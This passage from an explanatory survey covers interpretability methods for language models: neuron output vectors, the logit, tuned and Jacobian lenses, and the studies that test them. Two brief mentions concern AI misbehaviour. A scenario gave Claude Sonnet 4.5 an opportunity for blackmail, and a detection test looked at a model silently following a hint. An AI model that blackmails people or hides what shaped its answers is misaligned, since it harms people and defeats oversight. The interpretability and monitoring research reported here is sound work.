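*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November study from Anthropic's fellows program, examines what each neuron contributes to the output rather than which inputs activate it. For years most researchers had considered single neurons too muddled to study, because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which, unlike the direct product w' · v, accounts for what later layers usually do with the vector. They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

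Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", although the inputs alone would suggest that it has two unrelated functions. An automated description of when the neuron fires, the kind that much of the earlier work relied on, doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its output vector. Anyone who read that vector without checking the sign would get the wrong list of tokens.

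A single vector could still promote "John" and something unrelated at the same time. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure describes neurons' outputs, as measured with the Jacobian lens, so the same neurons could still fire on a wide mix of inputs.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports the case for shared coordinates. If the vector that adds "John" at layer 28 means about the same thing several layers earlier, the coordinates cannot rotate much between those layers. The statistics of the hidden states could still change with depth, as Belrose and colleagues found, without changing the meaning of individual directions.

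Nick Cammarata reached a similar view by a different count in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used an older model and weaker tools. Cammarata warns that the new estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. In one example, many apparently unrelated activations of a neuron for the Titanic came just before the word "boat". The neuron was responding to a likely next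 token, but the tool used to study it missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap count occasions when a neuron's output mixes unrelated concepts, while Cammarata counts poles by their overall function. Because these are different quantities, the estimates of 1 percent and 90 percent neither confirm nor contradict each other.

Researchers can use a model's behavior as a check that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with neurons' output vectors in the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and this worked about as well as trained steering methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

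Most predictions depend on far more neurons than that. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse units of computation in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons available to a token in each layer of one Qwen model, its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if every neuron in a large model had one clear meaning, a full account of a single next-token choice would be very long.

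Factual knowledge is also spread out. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An attribution for "John" would then list many modest contributions, and removing the largest might not change the answer.

### Pushing a candidate down

Geva and colleagues described promotion, but a component can also lower a token's score relative to its rivals, which researchers call suppression. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that suppression explains why language models are bad at counting letters. They gave models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and looked at the next token. The correct answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing would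 score 33 percent, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

The count was nevertheless present in the hidden states. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to predict it and tested them on unseen words. At the word's last token, accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers, and above 90 percent for letters within single tokens in the first layers of Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information was lost by then. The probes could recover the correct count whether or not the model gave it.

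One study applied the logit lens before and after individual blocks, on prompts that the model got wrong, to find where the error arose. It tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one, and counted any widening of this gap as suppression. Most of the suppression occurred in the last two layers.

| Component | Suppression in Qwen2.5-3B | Suppression in LLaMA 3.2 3B |
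|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, second-to-last layer | about 4% | negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| Feed-forward block, last layer | about 8% | about 7.5% |

The same pattern appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions, which still got only around 40 percent right.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the correct answer and then override it, but their numbers support only a weaker claim. The gap between the wrong answer and the correct one can widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one loses none. A last layer that favors "1" regardless of the word would produce the same result. The study also included only prompts the models answered incorrectly, so the gap had to become positive at some layer. Finding the count with a probe at the word's last token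 doesn't show that "3" was ever a leading candidate at the position where the model answers.

Better evidence comes from one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B. The patching test ran the model on a prompt with a changed word or letter and copied in the head's output from the original prompt. This should have moved the model towards the original answer, but it moved the model 10 to 15 percent of the way in the opposite direction. This is suppression in the strict sense, because restoring the head's original output lowered the original answer's score.

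Late layers can also weaken a correct candidate without favoring any particular wrong one. In the family-story task of Curth and colleagues, where the next word should be a relation such as "daughter", the logit lens gave the relation words a very high combined probability about two-thirds of the way up. In almost all the models, that probability dipped in the final layers and the distribution became more spread out. In the most extreme case, Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50 percent of the hardest stories right at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the output, where its top token was often a blank line like those on forms. Curth and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the prompt format didn't suit the model. They suggest that the general dip may be a form of calibration, in which the last layers lower overconfident predictions, even when the leading candidate is correct, because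 this would reduce the average training loss.

### Which candidates settle first

Gupta and colleagues, whose tuned lenses showed mostly common words in the early layers, also measured the layer at which a model's final choice first ranks at the top. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They suggest that the gap arises because early layers lack context and because the facts that a noun may depend on are stored in the middle feed-forward layers.

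Part of this order may come from the tuned lens's tendency to fall back on common words. If "the" ranks first at layer 5 on most inputs, it will seem to have been predicted early whenever it is correct. Gupta and colleagues saw the same order when they recorded the last time a token reached the top rank, rather than the first time. The lens's tendency could still explain the result, because a default word that is correct can stay at the top once it gets there, which makes its first and last arrivals the same.

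Gupta and colleagues' results on facts are harder to explain in this way. When a correct answer had three tokens, like "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked candidate at about layer 27 of Pythia on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. One-token answers became top-ranked at about layer 15. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict from the preceding words. It is more surprising that the first token takes so many layers, and they suggest that the model may have to anticipate the rest of the answer before it can begin.

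The top candidate token tends to become final at an earlier layer than the lower-ranked candidates. Geva and colleagues (2022) defined a saturation event as the layer after which the top token no longer changes. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to the second, third and lower places. They ran the logit lens on GPT2-XL for 60,000 tokens of news text and found that the places tended to become final in order. In their example, "toy" becomes final in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. They found the same order in a vision model and, for the first three places, in a speech model.

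Lioubashevski and colleagues think the model works through a series of tasks, finding the top token first, then the second, and so on, with a sharp switch between tasks. They present this as a challenge to the view that layers refine a guess gradually. A simple classifier identified the model's current task from a hidden state with 91 percent accuracy, against 20 percent by chance. They also tried to trigger the switch by copying hidden states between positions. In one text, the model's top prediction was "artist" both after "wanted" and after "the", but it became final at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they copied the layer-25 state from the first position into the next layer at the second, "artist" became final there at once. States from before the switch almost never had this effect in such tests.

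But they also found this order, for the first four places, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. Such a network has learned no tasks, so the order probably has a simpler cause. The top token can lose its place only to a token below it, while the third can be displaced from above or below. In a large vocabulary, the gaps between scores also tend to be widest among the highest-scoring tokens. If the later layers keep making small changes of similar size to all the scores, first place will become final before third place without any switch. The copying experiment also fits this explanation, since a state in which "artist" already has a secure lead should keep "artist" first wherever the state is copied.

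When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Software that samples from lower-ranked tokens could take this timing into account, although second-ranked tokens may simply settle earlier in passages that are easier to predict.

### Do harder inputs use more layers?

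If a model settles on easy tokens in early layers, it might reserve its later layers for hard ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in 2025 and found no sign of it. Later layers added much less to the residual stream than earlier ones, and models did not use them more on problems with more steps. Curth and colleagues suspected that averaging over whole answers could hide the effect. Their family stories always have a one-token answer, and difficulty is the number of relations the model has to combine, from 2 to 10.

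The pretrained models gave mixed results. In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the answer starting to emerge at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it started to emerge several layers earlier for the easy stories. Patching showed a more general effect, in which models tended to use more layers to combine information as the chain of relations grew longer.

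Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task itself. When the training preserved the models' general language ability, they did not reach plausible answers any earlier on easy stories, but they began combining information at earlier layers. The models showed the clearest adaptive use of depth when the training did not preserve that ability. They reached answers earlier on easy stories and used more layers overall to combine information.

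## The view that middle layers hold concepts and the next token appears only near the output

Many of the tokens that lenses show in the middle layers would make poor next tokens, contrary to the view that these layers hold a running guess at the next token. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the next token is another piece of the sequence, but in the middle layers the Jacobian lens shows words for the protein's function.

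The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic that makes the strongest case for a different view. They argue that the middle layers hold a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts the model is working with. Most of these words neither repeat the input nor predict the next token. The next token replaces them only in the last few layers.

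### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the later layers, while the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces them with a single matrix that approximates their typical effect.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in a hidden state. The later layers carry the change forward, and each number in the last hidden state shifts by some amount. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of the last state per unit of change in number j of the earlier one. For small changes,

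change in last state ≈ Jacobian × change in earlier state

In the toy example, the state before the last layer was (1, 2, 0), and one possible explanation was that the last layer swaps the first two numbers of every state. If so, raising either of those numbers by 0.1 raises the other one in the last state by 0.1, while the third number passes through unchanged. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 2, 0) gives the true last state, (2, 1, 0). The J-lens then ranks "mat" first, at 0.54, matching the model's output, whereas the logit lens ranked "floor" first, at 0.56.

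The J-lens doesn't help if the last layer instead adds (1, -1, 0) to every state. Adding a constant doesn't affect how changes in the state pass through the layer, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the J-lens gives "floor", just like the logit lens.

In a real model the Jacobian differs from text to text. On a prompt that asks for the capital of France, strengthening "France" in a middle layer raises the score of "Paris". Other prompts use "France" in other ways, and what they share is a tendency for the model to say "France" itself at some point. To isolate such general tendencies, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian:

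J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average covers every position t in a text, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's training data. There is one such matrix for each layer, and the readout is

J-lens = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity, this is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the changes at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. They found that averaging over as few as ten texts was enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding concepts the model was known to need.

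Each token's score is still a dot product. In the notation of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the score before the softmax amounts to

score = (v · h) / r

Here v is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the gain and multiplied by J. The divisor r comes from the normalization and is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on v · h. In the toy example, v for "mat" is (0.5, 1, 0), which is the direction for "floor" at the output. Real models seem to change their coordinates less drastically. In Sonnet 4.5, a token's J-lens direction is almost unrelated to its logit lens direction in the first third of the network, but a little past the halfway point the average cosine between them is about 0.7.

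### Why a state might hold "basketball"

The positions after t strongly influence what the J-lens finds. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, explains why with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model combines the two names to identify the person, and its feed-forward layers retrieve facts about him, such as "basketball" and "Chicago". The text has not mentioned a sport yet, and "basketball" is very unlikely to be the token right after "Jordan". But attention can fetch the fact later, at "of", to help predict the next token.

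A Jacobian that covered only the current position would mostly miss this, because strengthening "basketball" at "Jordan" hardly changes the next token. It does change the output at "of", so a Jacobian that includes later positions detects it. Nanda also expects the concept to have the same direction in many contexts. Many names can lead to "basketball", and many later predictions can depend on it, such as which stadium an article will mention, so the model can use one shared direction instead of a separate one for each combination. The example simplifies earlier research on how models recall facts and is not a J-lens readout.

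Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known word that appears neither in the input nor in the predicted output. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets. Its lead was small on two-step factual questions and associations and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a period or a line break.

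Nanda points out that most of the J-lens's measured gain comes from counting later tokens. When the Jacobian covered only the current position, the J-lens did only slightly better than the logit lens. Correcting the coordinates, which was decisive in the toy example, therefore seems to contribute little to the scores. It may still matter in practice, because Gurnee and colleagues found even the restricted version more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their tests could easily miss this advantage, since a word counts as found if it appears at any layer.

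This also raises a doubt about the main argument, because a lens that favors words that appear later in the text will naturally find words that don't fit as the next token. But the logit lens doesn't have this bias and finds many of the same words. On one two-step question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only in the upper layers.

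The tuned lens showed the answer, "red", as early as 38 percent of the way up the layers. Nanda explains that the J-lens is less likely to show the answer early because the Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger further reasoning steps.

### The J-space

Every layer has one J-lens direction per vocabulary token, far more than the hidden state has dimensions. Weighted sums of these directions can produce practically any vector, so it would mean little to say that a state is such a sum. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few token directions can produce with nonnegative weights. They usually allow up to 25 directions. With a limit of one, the J-space in the toy example would be four rays from the origin, one for each token. A limit of two would add the flat wedge between each pair of rays.

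An algorithm finds the part of a hidden state that lies in the J-space by adding token directions one at a time to approximate the state as closely as it can. Gurnee and colleagues counted how many it could add before further token directions helped less than random ones. The count was close to zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and had a median of about 25 in the middle layers. These directions never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

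So the claim that middle layers hold concepts, in this sense, applies to a small part of each state. To examine the rest, Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a large dictionary of features. At most about 15 percent of the features pointed mainly along a few J-lens directions without simply promoting the next token. Many of the features outside the J-space tracked details of the text, such as the variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

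The other 90 percent could also contain a guess at the next token. The tuned lens matches the model's output better than the J-lens does at every depth, but it is trained to match that output.

The J-space also has no single direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens could show the idea only as "black". A concept can also be missing from the readout while the model is using it. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the J-lens. "Past" did appear when the same passage came after a question about when the events took place.

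### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. The first runs to about 38 percent of the model's depth, the second from there to about 92 percent, and the third covers the last few layers. They call the middle band the workspace and the last one "motor", by analogy with the brain's control of movement. (*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "J-space" for the middle band, but in the original the term refers to a set of vectors.) They base the division mainly on these measurements:

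| Measurement | First band | Middle band | Last band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens tokens include the model's next token | almost never | slowly more often | much more often |
| Kurtosis of the J-lens scores | near zero | high | lower |
| How long the top J-lens token persists across nearby positions | about as long as chance predicts | longest | falls back towards chance |
| Similarity of the J-lens directions between layers | high within the band | high within the band | high within the band |

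Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is high when a few tokens score far above the others and near zero when the scores look like random noise. The third row is the most direct evidence for concepts, because the topic of a passage can stay the same for many tokens, while a next-token guess should change at almost every position, as the next token does.

The last row compares the geometry of the layers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues made a table of how similar every token's direction is to every other token's, then compared the tables between layers. Two layers can have almost the same table even if all the directions in one are rotated relative to the other. The tables fell into three blocks, a large one in the middle and a smaller one on each side. In some other models the change from block to block was more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers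 made the boundaries look sharper than they are.

All four measurements depend on the J-lens, so the first band may look empty only because the lens doesn't work there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran one test without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of the embeddings of two countries and gradually changed the proportions. As the blend changed, the hidden state in the early layers shifted smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something seems to change at that depth, but the test can't show whether earlier layers hold concepts that the lens misses.

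The upper boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues chose it after looking at the statistics, and they have no independent definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one. The next token sometimes appears in the middle band too. The first row of the table also depends heavily on the choice of lens. Through most of the network, the J-lens predicts the output worse than even the logit lens, so its late jump in accuracy doesn't show that the model settles on the next token late.

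### Citrus fruit in the middle of "crookedly"

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", where the only sensible next token is "edly".

At intermediate layers, the top tokens included "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. The next token, "edly", ranked first in the final layers. When the model was instructed to compute 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout at "ook" changed from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven", and again ended with the next token.

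The prompt caused these words to appear, since they almost never came up in runs without such an instruction. They are weaker evidence that the model was concentrating as told, because in both kinds of task, merely mentioning the target in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to focus on it.

"Orange" is very unlikely to be the token after "ook", which counts against the simple version of the running-guess view, in which the top tokens at each layer are the model's current best candidates. A defender of the view could reply that the same states may also contain "edly", ranked lower or encoded in a way that the J-lens doesn't pick up, but this reply gives up the simple version.

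Another readout shows a calculation in progress. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and correctly answered 49. Working it out takes three steps:

4 + 17 = 21

21 × 2 = 42

42 + 7 = 49

At the last position of the prompt, none of these three results appeared in the first third of the network. All three then rose together in the J-lens ranking until about 71 percent of the depth, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place at about 79 percent, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

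The values 21 and 42 appear to be steps in calculating 49 rather than early guesses that later layers corrected. The running-guess view is more plausible here because a number is due after the equals sign, but wrong guesses would be very unlikely to match the intermediate results in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced each value in the hidden states, one layer at a time, using directions they had found without the J-lens. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around 71 percent of the depth, replacing 42 at around 79 percent, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. The answer changed to what the new number implied. A different value in place of 21 was still doubled and had 7 added to it, which would not happen if 21 were a discarded guess.

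### English on the way to Chinese

The idea that middle layers hold concepts is older than the J-lens. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so that the logit lens could show the probability of both the Chinese word and the English one.

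In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the logit lens showed three phases. Up to about layer 40, it spread probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, it gave the English word "flower" the highest probability. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. The English phase also appeared when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, with no translation involved. When the model only repeated a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

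Wendler and colleagues suggest that the layers where "flower" has most of the probability represent the concept of a flower, and that this concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because almost 90 percent of Llama-2's training text was English. They prefer this to the more obvious explanation that the model translates into English, works out the answer, and translates back. They found that the hidden states aligned only weakly with the rows of the unembedding matrix until about layer 70, even while "flower" had most of the probability, so much of each state had no effect on the logit lens's output.

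The J-lens gives similar results on Claude. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the readout showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese character for "big". The word "Chinese" also appeared, which suggests the model represents the meaning and the output language separately. Changing the English words in the hidden state changed the Chinese answer.

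How English the middle layers look depends on the model. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) repeated the translation test on models that differ in multilingual ability. English words were strong competitors in Llama-2, weaker ones in Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. This fits Wendler and colleagues' explanation that the bias toward English comes from the training data.

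How much the hidden states appear to favor English also depends on the method. Bayazit and colleagues fitted a statistical model of where the hidden states for each language tend to lie, then used it to classify states by the language they most resembled. On the same states, the logit lens gave much more weight to English, while their model gave more to the language of the task. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Nanda suggests that token readouts might exaggerate English if the unembedding rows of English tokens are slightly longer. The scores of those tokens would then vary more, so they would rank at the top more often even when the state has no special connection to English.

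The middle layers also distinguish between languages. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of 400,000 sentences through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and checked which language's overall average was closest. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 to 99 percent of the sentences were closest to their own language's average. Martins and Dunn conclude that language, more than content, organizes the states at every layer. But this doesn't rule out shared concepts, because the result would be much the same if each language only added a fixed vector to a shared representation of the meaning.

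Transliteration, which rewrites a word in another script and keeps its sound instead of translating it, is a harder case for the concept view. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. From about layer 20 onwards, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the word in Latin letters, and the Devanagari characters replaced them only near the output. Latin pieces also appeared in the upper layers of the other models they tested, whether the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek. They caution that this shows what can be decoded from the states, not that the models need the Latin form.

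An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, provides causal evidence that the choice of script happens late in the network. Researchers ran prompts in Hindi written in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five attention heads, all in the upper part of the network, with those from matching prompts in Devanagari. When the replacement continued throughout the answer, the model switched to Devanagari on every prompt, while replacing five random heads never had this effect.

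The model selects the script late, which fits the view that the next token takes its final form only near the output. But "ka" is a piece of the coming word in a different alphabet, so it is closer to a draft of the next token than to a concept like "citrus fruit".

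## The view that token readouts partly reflect the instrument

Two lenses can give different lists of tokens for the same hidden state. On the two-step question about Mars, for example, the tuned lens showed the answer "red" early, while the J-lens showed "Mars" first. They can't both be right about how far the model had got toward the answer. Skeptics argue that part of every such list comes from the lens, and that researchers have often attributed that part to the model.

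### Readouts that work out the answer themselves

A probe with enough parameters can learn to do a task itself, instead of detecting that the network has done it. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns or verbs from their hidden states and gets 97 percent right. The states identify the words, so the probe may simply have memorized that "table" is usually a noun. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to catch this. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and compares the two results:

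selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Nothing would lead the network to represent random labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Its 97 percent accuracy on nouns and verbs is weak evidence that the states encode the distinction if it also scores 90 percent on random labels, and much stronger evidence if it scores close to chance on them. A course text from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, adds that each probe needs labels chosen in advance, and presents lenses as a more direct way to look at the states.

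The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, so it can't memorize anything, while the tuned lens has a trained matrix for every layer. The tuned lens's software documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes its output as "the best prediction that can be made from the model's intermediate representations". That prediction can include a result the model hasn't computed yet. For example, if a state represents "Mars" and a question about color, the best prediction is "red", even if no layer has computed that answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps.

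A small example shows why regression, which fits the line closest to the data, does this. Let x be how strongly a middle state represents "Mars". In half of the texts x is 0, and in the other half it is 2. The later layers work like a switch: they add 1 to the score of "red" if x is above 1, and nothing otherwise. The regression slope is

covariance of x and the score / variance of x = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

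For a text about Mars, the fitted line gives "red" a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full final score, even though the state contains only "Mars". The Jacobian instead measures the effect of a tiny change in x. Moving x slightly away from 0 or 2 doesn't flip the switch, so the slope is 0 at both points and the average slope is also 0. A lens built on that average doesn't show "red" at this layer. The tuned lens minimizes a divergence instead of a squared error, but its training rewards the same shortcut.

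An averaged Jacobian can still skip ahead a little. If the later layers respond gradually, strengthening "Mars" raises the score for "red", and some of that effect remains after averaging. By Stein's lemma, the average slope would equal the regression slope if x followed a bell curve and nothing else influenced the score. The J-lens therefore has an advantage only to the extent that concepts are mostly either absent or clearly present, or that the regression attributes the effect of other information to the concept.

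In 2023 Belrose and colleagues defended the tuned lens by showing that the directions it relies on most also tend to affect the model's output, but this doesn't settle whether the model has already computed the tokens that the lens reads out. Suppose a hidden state represents "Mars" and the lens reads out "red". Removing "Mars" would take "red" out of both the lens's readout and the model's output, even if the model had not yet computed "red" at that layer.

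The problem may be worse for methods that use a second language model to describe a hidden state in sentences, because that model has its own knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such descriptions reveal anything about the first model's workings or only repeat information about its input. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites a test of one such method, Patchscopes, in which familiar word associations could override what the hidden state contained.

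In one preregistered test, an independent researcher used the J-lens to detect when a version of Qwen2.5 7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method that weighed only the words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the researcher had set in advance. So it isn't clear that the lens added anything to reading the text.

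### Common tokens start ahead

Part of a token's score may not depend on the text. In GPT-2, the learned offset in the final normalization adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and this amount tends to be larger for common tokens. A lens that reuses the output formula has the same bias toward common tokens.

Researchers usually grade a lens by the rank it gives the correct token, which favors lenses that rank common tokens highly. If the frequencies of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, the tenth most common token would be a tenth as frequent as the most common one, and about 170 tokens would make up half of all text. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always listed tokens from most to least common would then give the correct token a median rank of about 170, compared with about 25,000 for a random order. A median rank of 170 looks like a partial success, even though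 the list contains no information about the hidden state.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives an example from language models that take images as input. It compared the scores of "dog" and "cat" read from the hidden states at small patches of a picture. Until about layer 45, the logit lens scored "dog" above "cat" on patches that showed a cat, in pictures without a dog. Testing only pictures of dogs would have led to the conclusion that the lens could recognize dogs.

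To correct for this, they subtracted how often "dog" won on cats from how often it won on dogs. By this measure, the J-lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer onward, while the logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50. But by the same measure, the logit lens did better than the J-lens in the late layers of three Qwen models that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

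### The J-lens on GPT-2

In September 2026 a newcomer to the field compared the logit lens and the J-lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The main score was the median rank each lens gave the model's top choice for the next token, over 60 prompts not used for fitting. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer tested. The J-lens's was in the thousands in the early layers, worse than the fixed list in the Zipf example, and fell to between 5 and 38 only in the last two.

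A second score was the log probability that each lens, applied at layer 9, gave to the tokens up to five positions ahead. This should have suited the J-lens better, because its Jacobian takes later positions into account. In the small model, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it typically gave those tokens several thousand times less probability. In the medium model, the gap grew with distance from 5.0 to 7.3 nats, but it was smaller than in the small model at every distance. The author nevertheless took these results as a sign that the J-lens gets worse with scale.

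The author then looked for something that might explain the defeat:

- Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, as it should.
- Fitting the Jacobian on 150 texts instead of 30 changed almost nothing.
- The fixed part of the tokens' scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of their frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The J-lens still lost at every layer.
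- Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the fit improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind.

The last result is awkward for anyone who treats a J-lens readout as a plain measurement, since a single setting changed the ranks twentyfold.

One change did improve the J-lens's rank scores, but only by turning the lens into something close to a fixed list of common tokens. When the author kept only the largest 1 percent of the Jacobian's entries, the J-lens scored best at 7 of the 11 layers. Its top five tokens were all fillers such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts. The entries that were kept belonged to two dimensions of GPT-2's hidden states that are known for abnormally large values.

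The GPT-2 comparison is weaker evidence against the J-lens than the tally of layers suggests. It was a first project, used AI-written code, and tested a model on which the logit lens works unusually well. The author fitted the Jacobian on only 30 to 150 texts, but that probably matters little, since ten were nearly enough on Claude. More importantly, the main score measures how well a lens predicts the output, and the J-lens is also worse than the logit lens at this through most of Claude's layers. Supporters of the J-lens recommend it for finding intermediate words that the model doesn't output, which the comparison didn't test.

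In a July 2026 test, an independent researcher gave five small models 90 two-step questions. For the questions each model answered correctly, the researcher checked whether the J-lens showed the intermediate word in the middle layers.

| Model | Correct answers | Intermediate word readable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 15 | 8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 14 |
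| Qwen3 1.7B, before instruction training | 37 | 26 |

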